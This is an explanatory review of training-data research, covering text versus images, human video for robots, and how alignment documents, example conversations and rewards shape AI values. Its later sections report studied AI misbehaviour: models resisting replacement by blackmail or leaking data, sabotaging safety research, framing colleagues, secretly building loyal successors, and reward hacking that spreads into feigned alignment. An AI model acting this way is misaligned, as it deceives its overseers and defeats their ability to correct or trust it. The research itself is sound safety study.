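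Sixteen of the models had 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source. The models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food did best on tests of counting, spatial position and visual puzzles. The result for code is more surprising than the results for art and food, since people who write about those subjects describe how things look. When another model classified passages from the main sources, only 3.7 percent of the code described anything visible, compared with 27 percent of ordinary web text.

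Han and colleagues then varied the proportions of reasoning text and visual description. A little text about the visible world helped and more added almost nothing, while results kept improving until about three quarters of the training text involved reasoning. The best blend had about 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description. However, the blends' average scores all fell between 30.7 and 32.7 percent, and Han and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the exact proportions are unreliable. In a larger test, two models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens. The one with more reasoning text and less visual description scored 38.6 percent on questions about images, compared with 37.3 percent for the other.

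Text did much less for perception, such as reading words in a photograph or recognising its contents. These skills depended more on the image network and on later training with pictures. When Han and colleagues removed the perception examples from that training, scores on perception tests fell most, whereas removing the reasoning examples lowered reasoning scores only modestly. Of the single sources, ordinary web text was the best preparation for perception. Its advantage was greatest for objects that filled less than 60 percent of the picture, perhaps because varied text covers many small things that a specialised source leaves out.

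Training on text therefore replaced some of the visual training a model would otherwise need, mainly the part that teaches it to reason about what is in a picture. Even that reasoning was weak in these small models. Raising the share of code in the training text from zero to 100 percent increased the proportion of logically sound explanations from 4.5 to 9.5 percent. Models can sometimes answer questions about pictures from the wording alone, so a good score doesn't always mean that a model used the picture.

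### Watching people before controlling a robot

Robots also need data that records how to move. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex*, an Apple project, that the internet contains no large body of data on skilled hand movements comparable to its text and images. The usual source is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control and the robot learns to copy the recording. Film from a head-mounted camera is much cheaper, but human hands differ from robot hands, and film doesn't record the commands that would make a robot do the same thing. Researchers use software to estimate the position of the hands in each frame, then train a model to predict how the hands will move next. These vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce movements.

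The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested how much a few hours of human video can add. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from a model trained on many robots and tasks. For each of four tasks, they collected 3 to 5 hours of human video showing something missing from the robot data, and fine-tuned the model on equal shares of human and robot data. The scores are percentages of successful attempts for the two tidying tasks and of correctly placed items for the other two.

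| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53 | 63 |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57 | 78 |

In the egg task, the robot data and the video taught the robot different things. The robot had already learned to pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but it had not learned to sort eggs, and it learned the sorting rule from the video. The video couldn't have taught it to grip, because Kareer and colleagues did not try to estimate how far the human hand was open and relied on the robot data for that.

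This transfer appeared only when the model had already trained on enough varied robot data. The researchers repeated the test with models trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the combinations of tasks and scenes recorded on the target types of robot. Human video brought no benefit to models trained on none or a quarter of the combinations, but it clearly helped those trained on three quarters or more, and it helped most when the earlier training also included other types of robot. The models' internal representations of human and robot data also overlapped more as the variety increased. For egg sorting, more varied robot data soon stopped improving the score by itself, but it kept increasing the gain from human video. Human video and robot data were therefore complements in this experiment, much as text and practice were for a model trained on too little text.

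Once the model had this background, human video could replace new robot data for some tasks. For the eggs and the dresser, human video worked about as well as a similar number of hours of teleoperated robot data, but robot data was clearly better for clearing the table. On that task, Kareer and colleagues also tried 7.45 hours of data from a different robot arm. Like the human video, it helped but did not match data from the target robot, so human video may work like data from another kind of robot.

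### Thousands of hours of human video

NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used far more video, training models on up to 20,854 hours of people working in homes, shops and factories. Each model then received the same robot demonstrations, usually 100 for each of five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap, sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

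Twenty times as much video is about 4.3 doublings, so each doubling was worth on average:

> (0.71 − 0.30) / 4.3 ≈ 0.095 points

If the gain per doubling was steady, going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours helped as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. That is a worsening exchange rate, even though Zheng and colleagues describe the results as showing no diminishing returns. They also report that the error in predicting human hand movements fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the hours:

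> error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(hours)

This formula can't be right as printed, because it gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours. The logarithm may be base 10, which would give a plausible fall from 0.015 to 0.011. The pattern of equal gains per doubling doesn't depend on the base.

Here human video helped without earlier training on robots, which seems to contradict Kareer and colleagues. The amount of video may explain the difference. Kareer and colleagues used a few hours of video about particular tasks, so the variety had to come from robot data. Zheng and colleagues' video covered nearly 10,000 scenes and 6,000 tasks and may have provided enough variety itself. They also converted the estimated finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. When they trained on wrist movements alone, the robot did poorly at all the tasks and often gripped tools too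 weakly. Much of the video's value therefore came from the added movement data, which someone watching the same video would not get.

A small amount of robot data still made a large difference. Zheng and colleagues recorded people and a robot doing 344 similar tasks at matching tables, producing about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. After training on the large video collection and then on this matched set, a model could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. It could also learn to unscrew water bottles from the same number of demonstrations per bottle, scoring 0.55. Models that lacked either the video or the matched set failed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video amplifies robot data instead of replacing it.

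### Human video when robot data is already there

The gains are smaller in *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a university-led study that held the robot data fixed. It trained models on about 350 hours of real and simulated robot data plus 1 to 100 percent of a 1,848-hour collection of human video, then fine-tuned them on simulated kitchen tasks. With a hundredfold increase in human video, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for an ordinary vision-language-action model, and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for a model that also learned to predict future video frames. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so chance could produce a difference of this size in either model. The prediction errors on data from a real robot are stronger evidence. Wrist-position errors fell by about 20 percent, while finger-movement errors showed no consistent decline.

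Yuan and colleagues suggest that human and robot fingers are too different, and that software estimates finger positions too inaccurately. Their choice to train models to predict fingertip positions could also matter. When Zheng and colleagues tried a fingertip format, it gave less reliable results than joint angles because small errors could imply impossible hand shapes. When Yuan and colleagues reduced each description accompanying the video to a verb and an object, their models predicted the robot's wrist movements less accurately. Detailed text makes an hour of video more useful, so text and video are complements here.

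The amount of robot data that human video can replace varies across these studies. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment called HumanScale in which carefully selected human demonstrations were better for pretraining than an equal amount of robot data, but robot data worked better in Kareer and colleagues' table-clearing task. An hour of human video seems to help most early in training, where variety matters, and least when the robot has to learn the exact movements for one job.

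Simulation has a similar limit. In a 2025 study of a robot that pushes an object across a table, Adam Wei and colleagues found that simulated demonstrations greatly improved performance when real ones were scarce. The gains levelled off as they added more simulated data, but adding real data raised the level that performance could reach. The exchange rate in the first section levelled off in the same way, but here a little real data keeps additional simulated data useful for longer.

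### Practice after imitation

A robot that only copies people is prone to the compounding mistakes described earlier, and it also learns their hesitations and pace. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence tried to overcome both limits through practice. They started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempted the task, and a person recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

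A second model, the value function, learned from these records to predict how many more steps the robot would need to finish. Every step costs one point and a failure costs many, so a higher value means a quicker expected finish. The training method, called RECAP, uses the change in this prediction to judge each movement:

> advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after N steps − value now

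Suppose (with invented numbers) that the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 100 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts another 40. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the shirt had slipped and the new prediction were 80, the advantage would be −50 − 80 + 100 = −30. Movements with an advantage above a threshold are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative". The model trains on all of them, including those from failed attempts, with the label as part of its input. When the trained model controls the robot, the label is always set to "positive", so the model produces movements like those that went well. Unlike plain SFT on recorded attempts, this lets the robot learn from its failures without learning to repeat them.

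Practice more than doubled the robot's successful completions per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold boxes for real packaging in a factory. Amin and colleagues also trained models on the same robot data with two standard methods, and RECAP did considerably better than the one based on policy gradients, the family that includes GRPO. The benefit of experience therefore depended on how the model learned from it.

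Human operators could watch some attempts and take over when the robot was going wrong, much as the expert does in DAgger. RECAP always labels these corrections as positive. The corrections showed the robot how to recover from large mistakes and helped it find actions it might never have tried. But Amin and colleagues did not expect corrections to be enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and a person can't correct subtle faults such as slowness. The model that produced the main results was trained on both unaided attempts and corrections, so its gains don't measure the effect of unaided practice alone.

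The results also don't establish how many demonstrations a given amount of practice can replace, since none of the baselines received a similar amount of extra demonstrations instead of practice. Extra demonstrations might have fixed some of the same mistakes, though the robot would still have worked at the operators' pace. The results do show that practice could add a great deal after tens of thousands of hours of imitation. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes how another team later adapted the method to a different robot model for work in shops. People still had to judge the attempts of Physical Intelligence's robot and rescue some of them, so practice reduced the need for further demonstrations more than the need for human work.

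## Experiments on values learned from text before fine-tuning

Nearly all the experiments so far measured skill. A capable model can still lie or try to escape human control, so its values matter too. Here, a model's values are the choices it tends to make when it has several options. Developers mostly work on values in post-training, but by then the model has read a great deal about right and wrong and about how AI systems behave. Several teams have tested whether a model can learn values from such text, usually by adding a small amount of it to pretraining. They agree that it can to some extent, but disagree about whether the text has to come early.

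### Reading about AI systems

The web contains many accounts, from science fiction to safety research, of AI systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A chatbot works by predicting what an AI assistant would write next, so if most of the AIs described in its training text behave this way, it might predict the same behavior for the assistant and so behave that way itself. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what a system's developers and users intend.

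In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens in midtraining. For one model, they used a keyword filter to remove documents that discussed AI or showed robots and other non-human minds behaving badly. They replaced these documents, which made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, with other web documents. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs did the wrong thing in one model's synthetic documents and the right thing in the other's.

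The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two options each, which another language model had written from publications on AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers had generated thousands of documents each about similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no documents of their own. These are the percentages of misaligned choices:

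| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. The evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does harm is weaker. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the models at 45 and 51 percent may have had no settled preference. The filter also removed many technical documents about machine learning, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the missing text mattered.

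The added documents closely resembled the test, describing an AI that faced much the same choice and explaining why it rejected the alternative. Even the textbook questions had the same two-option format, covered similar subjects and were written by the same model. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including out-of-copyright novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, but this worked far less well. They suggest that much of a story is plot and scenery, and that its situations may be too unlike the high-stakes ones in the test. The models hardly differed on a questionnaire about broad traits such as agreeableness. The good examples seem to have taught the model what AIs do in certain kinds of dilemma rather than improving its character in general.

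### What post-training left in place

All four models then had the same post-training: SFT on about two million conversations, followed by direct training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples still led the one trained on ordinary text by 25 points.

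This post-training was a weak baseline because its safety examples dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test was about deception and seeking power. OLMo 2, a released model of similar size that was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned option 8 percent of the time with the same prompt. Its pretraining also differed, but its score suggests that a developer can reach the same result on this test by other means. Training on the good examples also lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

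The lead persisted through another 730 million tokens of fine-tuning on quiz questions and code, but it did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained the models on bad medical advice, for example, all of them began to give extreme answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The result for bad examples doesn't fit the hypothesis well. A model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining ended at 21 percent, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct misbehaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had already improved sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still being trained on bad examples.

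OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the same hypothesis. In most settings, documents about misaligned AIs improved behaviour as much as documents about aligned ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from familiarising the model with the difference between good and bad conduct, and less from providing a role model. Neither kind broadly improved results on tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers.

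### Late documents

Tice and colleagues also varied when models were trained on the documents. Some models were trained on them only in midtraining, the last 9 percent of training before post-training. Others were trained on them in an extra stage at the very end, which was about 0.2 percent of the total and drew half its text from the documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. The columns for post-trained models use the same prompt as before.

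| When the documents arrived | Synthetic tokens | Good examples, before and after post-training | Bad examples, before and after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9, then 9 | 51, then 21 |
| Last 9 percent | 0.5 billion | 6, then 14 | 67, then 42 |
| Last 0.2 percent | 0.5 billion | 1, then 9 | 74, then 43 |

Documents added late in pretraining changed the base models most. After post-training, half a billion tokens of good examples added at the end had as much effect as 5.5 billion spread throughout. A developer can therefore test new documents on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

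The midtraining result is less certain. Good examples in midtraining gave about four fifths of the benefit of good examples throughout when the model had the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, but only half without it. Tice and colleagues trained one model per recipe, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of this.

Bad examples given late also left the models worse than the baseline after post-training, unlike those given throughout. Late examples should have made misbehaviour just as familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't explain why the ones given throughout were harmless.

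### Reflections throughout pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They started from the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If that is right, the assistant's values depend on which characters the pretraining text made available, so a developer could write the desired character into that text from the beginning.

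Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. Another language model then added short first-person reflections to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, half of them chosen because a classifier had marked them as harmful. In an invented example, a forum post about secretly reading a partner's messages might be interrupted by a sentence in which the character objects that this violates the partner's privacy and cites the relevant article. A special marker preceded each reflection, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's answers. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the training text.

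Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in a final stage, and some at both times. Two kinds of comparison model had no reflections in their training data. One was trained on the ordinary text, and the other did not learn from the harmful documents. All the models then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to express the same constitution.

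The main test of values used dilemmas that the reflections had not been written to cover. In one, an AI discovers that the results of a trial for a life-saving drug are fabricated. It can report this, or hide it so that patients keep the drug. Minder and colleagues measured how often a model preferred an option that an audit had confirmed as risky, such as one involving deception. These are the advantages of early reflections, in percentage points:

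| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early over late, new dilemmas | 4 | 19 |
| Early over none, new dilemmas | 2 | 18 |
| Early over late, hard questions on the constitution | 7 | 14 |

At the larger scale, late reflections did no better on the dilemmas than no reflections. The two models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while the rest ranked learning and creativity highest. The improvement from early reflections did not extend to dilemmas about resisting human correction, where the model without reflections made the fewest risky choices.

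The growth from 4 to 19 points is the most important result for developers of large models, but it was measured at two scales that differ in both model size and amount of text. The reported margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. Testing at a third, larger scale would show whether the trend is real.

### Early reading needs matching post-training

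Before post-training, the early reflections made little visible difference. The larger model trained on them made risky choices on the dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the one trained without them. The gap reached 18 points after SFT, but the prompts also changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Akter and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of reasoning data sometimes appeared only after later training.

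This happened only when the SFT answers matched the reflections. When Minder and colleagues used the same requests with ordinary answers from the original datasets, the early model's extra gain on the dilemmas disappeared. Resistance to attacks also fell. For the model with both early and late reflections, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded 39 percent of the time after ordinary SFT and 12 percent after SFT with matching answers. Early reflections and matching answers are therefore complements, and a developer who uses only one loses most of the benefit.

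To test whether anything from the reflections reached the assistant directly, Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five such articles, the early model still cited the missing article 21 percent as often as usual, while the model without reflections never did. This is clear evidence of transfer from pretraining, but citing an article is more like remembering a rule than caring about it.

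### Why the two studies disagree about timing

In one study, documents in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, but in the other, reflections late in training barely changed a model's values. The experiments differ in enough ways that both results could be right.

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
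| Added text | Whole documents about what AIs do | Short first-person comments on ordinary pages |
| Late stage | Mixed with other text | Reflections only |
| SFT answers | Unrelated to the documents | Written from the same constitution |
| Main test | Situations close to those in the documents | Dilemmas the reflections did not target |

Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. In some tests, a model that has just read thousands of accounts of AIs making the right choice only has to recognise a similar situation, while the dilemmas require it to apply a principle to a new one. But late reflections also did little to improve answers to questions about the constitution itself, which they had discussed at length.

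The added texts also work differently. A document that describes how AIs behave applies directly to a model whose prompt identifies it as an AI, which may be why the good examples had such a large effect before post-training. Learning from reflections could well take longer, because each one gives a single character's opinion of a single page. The model has to infer the character's values from millions of these comments, and post-training then has to connect the character with the assistant.

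The late stage used by Minder and colleagues may have put late reflections at a disadvantage, because it replaced the normal final stage of pretraining and trained the model to predict only the reflections, with the documents as context. In a separate experiment at the smaller scale, they included reflections throughout pretraining but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents. That model did barely better on questions about the constitution than one without reflections. Reflections may therefore work best when the model is also learning to predict the surrounding text, which the late stage did not allow. However, the model trained on reflections both early and late went through the same final stage and kept its better values, so that stage did not erase what the model had learned earlier.

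Nobody has yet given both kinds of text, early and late, to otherwise identical models and run both tests on them. For now, the safest reading is that a model can learn from late exposure how an AI should act in familiar kinds of situations, but may need earlier and more varied exposure to learn broader priorities.

### Refusing harmful requests

The case for starting early is weaker for refusals. Minder and colleagues tested models on eight sets of harmful requests and attacks, and reflections introduced late made the models at least as resistant as those introduced early. Refusal is a narrower habit than honesty in a new dilemma, and post-training targets it directly.

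Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to introduce safety material depends on how the model produces its answers. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety material at the start, after 20 percent of training or after 60 percent. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. The safety material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses, and harmful pages with a warning tag scattered through them.

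With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were usually the safest, and a model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, a start at 20 percent was best. With a search method that generates several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the warning tag, the earliest start was best. This method relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, and longer training probably strengthens that association.

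Starting earlier also meant using more safety material in total, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. Their results fit the earlier finding that filtering alone is a poor substitute for good examples, since a model trained without text about harm has little basis for recognising it.

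### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) show that a value learned late can fade quickly. They chose concern for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new text easier to see. Their documents resembled reports from research institutes. The documents presented concern for animals as part of competent work and as something that helpful AI systems naturally develop, rather than giving moral instructions.

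In the main experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh took a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had already been through post-training and trained it on about 2,500 to 3,000 of these documents. The test had 26 open questions about subjects such as farming and city planning, and another language model graded the answers. The model trained on the documents scored 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for one trained on example conversations about animals. After SFT on 2,500 unrelated examples, its score fell to 48 percent. After 5,000, it scored 52 percent and no longer led the other model.

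The effect of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted through training on millions of conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differed because they added documents to a model that had already been post-trained, while the earlier study started from base models. But in another of their experiments they started from a base model, and ordinary SFT again greatly reduced its compassion. The amount of text is at least as likely an explanation, since their documents came to about 5 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the smallest amount in the earlier study. They also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

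Some of what the models learned did carry over to a new subject. Models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further SFT. The animal documents never mentioned people, so the models had learned something broader than a rule about animals. However, nobody had checked the grading model against human experts, and the researchers ran many statistical comparisons without allowing for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

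Later training can also weaken values that a model learned early, but a small amount of the original training data can help restore them. When Minder and colleagues continued training their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, all the models made worse choices in the dilemmas, though those that had read reflections early still chose better than the others. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT brought compliance back to about 2 percent and largely restored the choices in the dilemmas, whether the model had read reflections early, late or not at all.

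## Experiments comparing documents, examples and rewards as sources of values

Most of the experiments on early reading varied when a model read about good conduct, but a developer also has to decide how to teach it. To teach an AI system to accept being replaced, for example, the developer can explain this behavior in documents, show it in example conversations, or reward the model for it. If these methods were interchangeable, the developer could use whichever was cheapest. Researchers have mostly compared them two at a time.

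### One set of examples, two values

An example conversation shows what to do but often not why. An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie may care about price, about American products, or only about cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this ambiguity to test what documents add. They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a developer wants a model to behave. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. For each spec, they trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on synthetic documents about that spec. They then used SFT to train both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

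Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Models trained on the documents and then given general chat training, without the cheese conversations, showed the intended values more weakly. Documents and examples therefore complemented each other here, much as Minder and colleagues' early reflections needed matching answers in SFT.

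Li and colleagues then tried a value with more at stake. In the test, a model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data, for example, or by putting an employee in danger. The spec explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The SFT examples were short conversations that didn't resemble the test. These are the percentages of misaligned behaviour:

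| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the combination. This is plainly true of Qwen2.5-32B, but with Qwen3-32B, examples with written reasoning achieved by themselves about 85 percent of the reduction that the combination achieved.

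### How many examples the documents replaced

They also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Training on the documents first reduced the number of examples Qwen2.5-32B needed to do equally well by a factor of about 40. For Qwen3-32B, the factor was 60 for examples without written reasoning and 10 for examples with it.

These factors leave out the cost of the documents. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,250 examples with the documents did as well as 75,000 without them, a factor of 60. The documents would then have replaced 73,750 examples:

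> 41,000,000 tokens / 73,750 examples ≈ 556 tokens per example

The documents would reduce the total amount of text only if the average example were longer than that. With a factor of 10, they would have replaced 11,250 examples, using about 3,600 tokens of documents for each example replaced, which would be much less worthwhile unless good examples are hard to get.

The exchange rate also fell from 10 towards 1 as the amount of data grew. At the largest amounts, Qwen3-32B did about as well with reasoned examples alone as with documents and examples together. Enough examples may rule out the wrong explanations, which would make the documents redundant. But misalignment was near zero in both cases, so the test may have become too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues also trained only one model for each point on these curves. Documents seem most useful when examples are scarce, and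 it isn't clear how much they add for a company that can produce hundreds of thousands of examples.

The content of the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that gave the reason for each rule and one that split each rule into many narrower ones. Both additions reduced misalignment. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with the narrower rules and 2 percent with the reasons. More rules can partly replace an explanation, but they also give a model more wording to misuse.

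### Right actions and the reasons for them

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments that Anthropic ran on its own models. The company also built most of the tests and data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of scenarios that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime.

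The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and ran SFT on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to act openly, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more fully. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the responses, and misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

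This comparison is fairly clean because both datasets had the same situations, format and final choice, and Claude wrote the responses. The main difference was whether the response gave good reasons. A model that ignores an opportunity for blackmail may not have noticed it, or may have been working on another task, so the action alone is a weak lesson in values.

Nearly tripling the better dataset, to about 85 million tokens, lowered the rate to about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues matched this with only 3 million tokens of text in which a person describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. One token of advice replaced about 28 tokens of examples that resembled the test. This ratio depends on the target rate. About 30 million tokens of the test-like examples were enough to reach 3 percent, so for that easier target the figures show only that advice was at least 10 times as efficient.

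The advice format was not enough by itself. In the last step of writing the data, Claude compared each answer with its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer to fit. When the training data skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than before training. The requests were about dilemmas with or without the step, so the improvement it brought must have come from the quality of the answers.

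The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on a broader automated assessment, ahead of both models trained on test-like examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those examples. Training on examples close to a test can therefore work as well as more general moral training on that test without fixing the underlying problem.

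### The same facts as documents and as conversations

Kutasov and colleagues also isolated the effect of format. They turned documents about Claude's values into conversations in which a person asks a suitable question and the assistant answers with nearly the same text. On open questions about values, the two formats produced similar results, but models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer facts about it than models trained on the conversations. The researchers suspect that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

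A model can know what the constitution contains without following it. A team at Google DeepMind combined documents and conversations to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of desirable traits. Documents were much better than conversations at teaching it to name the traits, but early versions trained on documents didn't reliably show them in conversation. Conversations improved scores on all the alignment tests, and documents improved scores on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the conversations. The team spent weeks getting documents to work at all, because training on them often damaged the model's other abilities.

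Conversations had a different fault, which was that sensible examples could together teach a pattern nobody intended. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the team wrote many examples of it doing so. The model then asked for clarification about everything, including the sum of 1 and 1. A document can state when a habit applies, but a set of examples has to include enough cases where it doesn't.

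In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed only by general SFT, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. But models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The values seem to have become attached partly to a character the models knew about, and not fully to the models themselves.

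The gains lasted when Kutasov and colleagues continued training with RL on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. All the models improved, and those trained on the documents stayed ahead. But when OpenAI tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, their effects mostly faded after reasoning training. OpenAI's later training covered mathematics, code and reasoning questions and deliberately excluded safety training, while Anthropic's RL rewarded the kind of behaviour its documents encouraged. The documents also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

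Kutasov and colleagues report that using the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to using them in SFT. This comes close to directly comparing demonstrating a value with rewarding it, but they give no figures. The variety of situations seems to matter for rewards too. When they added tool descriptions to RL tasks that didn't need tools, and made the instructions more varied, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. They don't think their documents and examples can replace good RL or stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

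### What a flawed reward teaches

Rewards can also teach a model something nobody meant to reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose scoring had flaws. A model could exploit these flaws to get full marks without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. The models had already learned about the flaws from documents or from their instructions.

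After RL taught the models to exploit the scoring, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share their developers' goals. The reward covered only the coding tasks, so the models had generalised from cheating on those tasks to much broader misconduct.

When the training instructions described exploiting the scoring as acceptable, the models still learned to do it, but the wider misconduct mostly did not appear. This technique is called inoculation prompting. A model that exploits the scoring against its developers' wishes is also practising disobedience. As with the cheese, models learned different values from similar behaviour because they had different explanations for it.

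Later studies suggest that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment but does not always do so. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models usually learned to exploit the scoring, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. Much of the increase in misalignment came from one test, in which the model could frame a human colleague for misconduct. One 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65 percent of attempts, but its average misalignment rate across all the tests was 12.8 percent.

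Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The five models that learned to exploit the scoring scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit the scoring.

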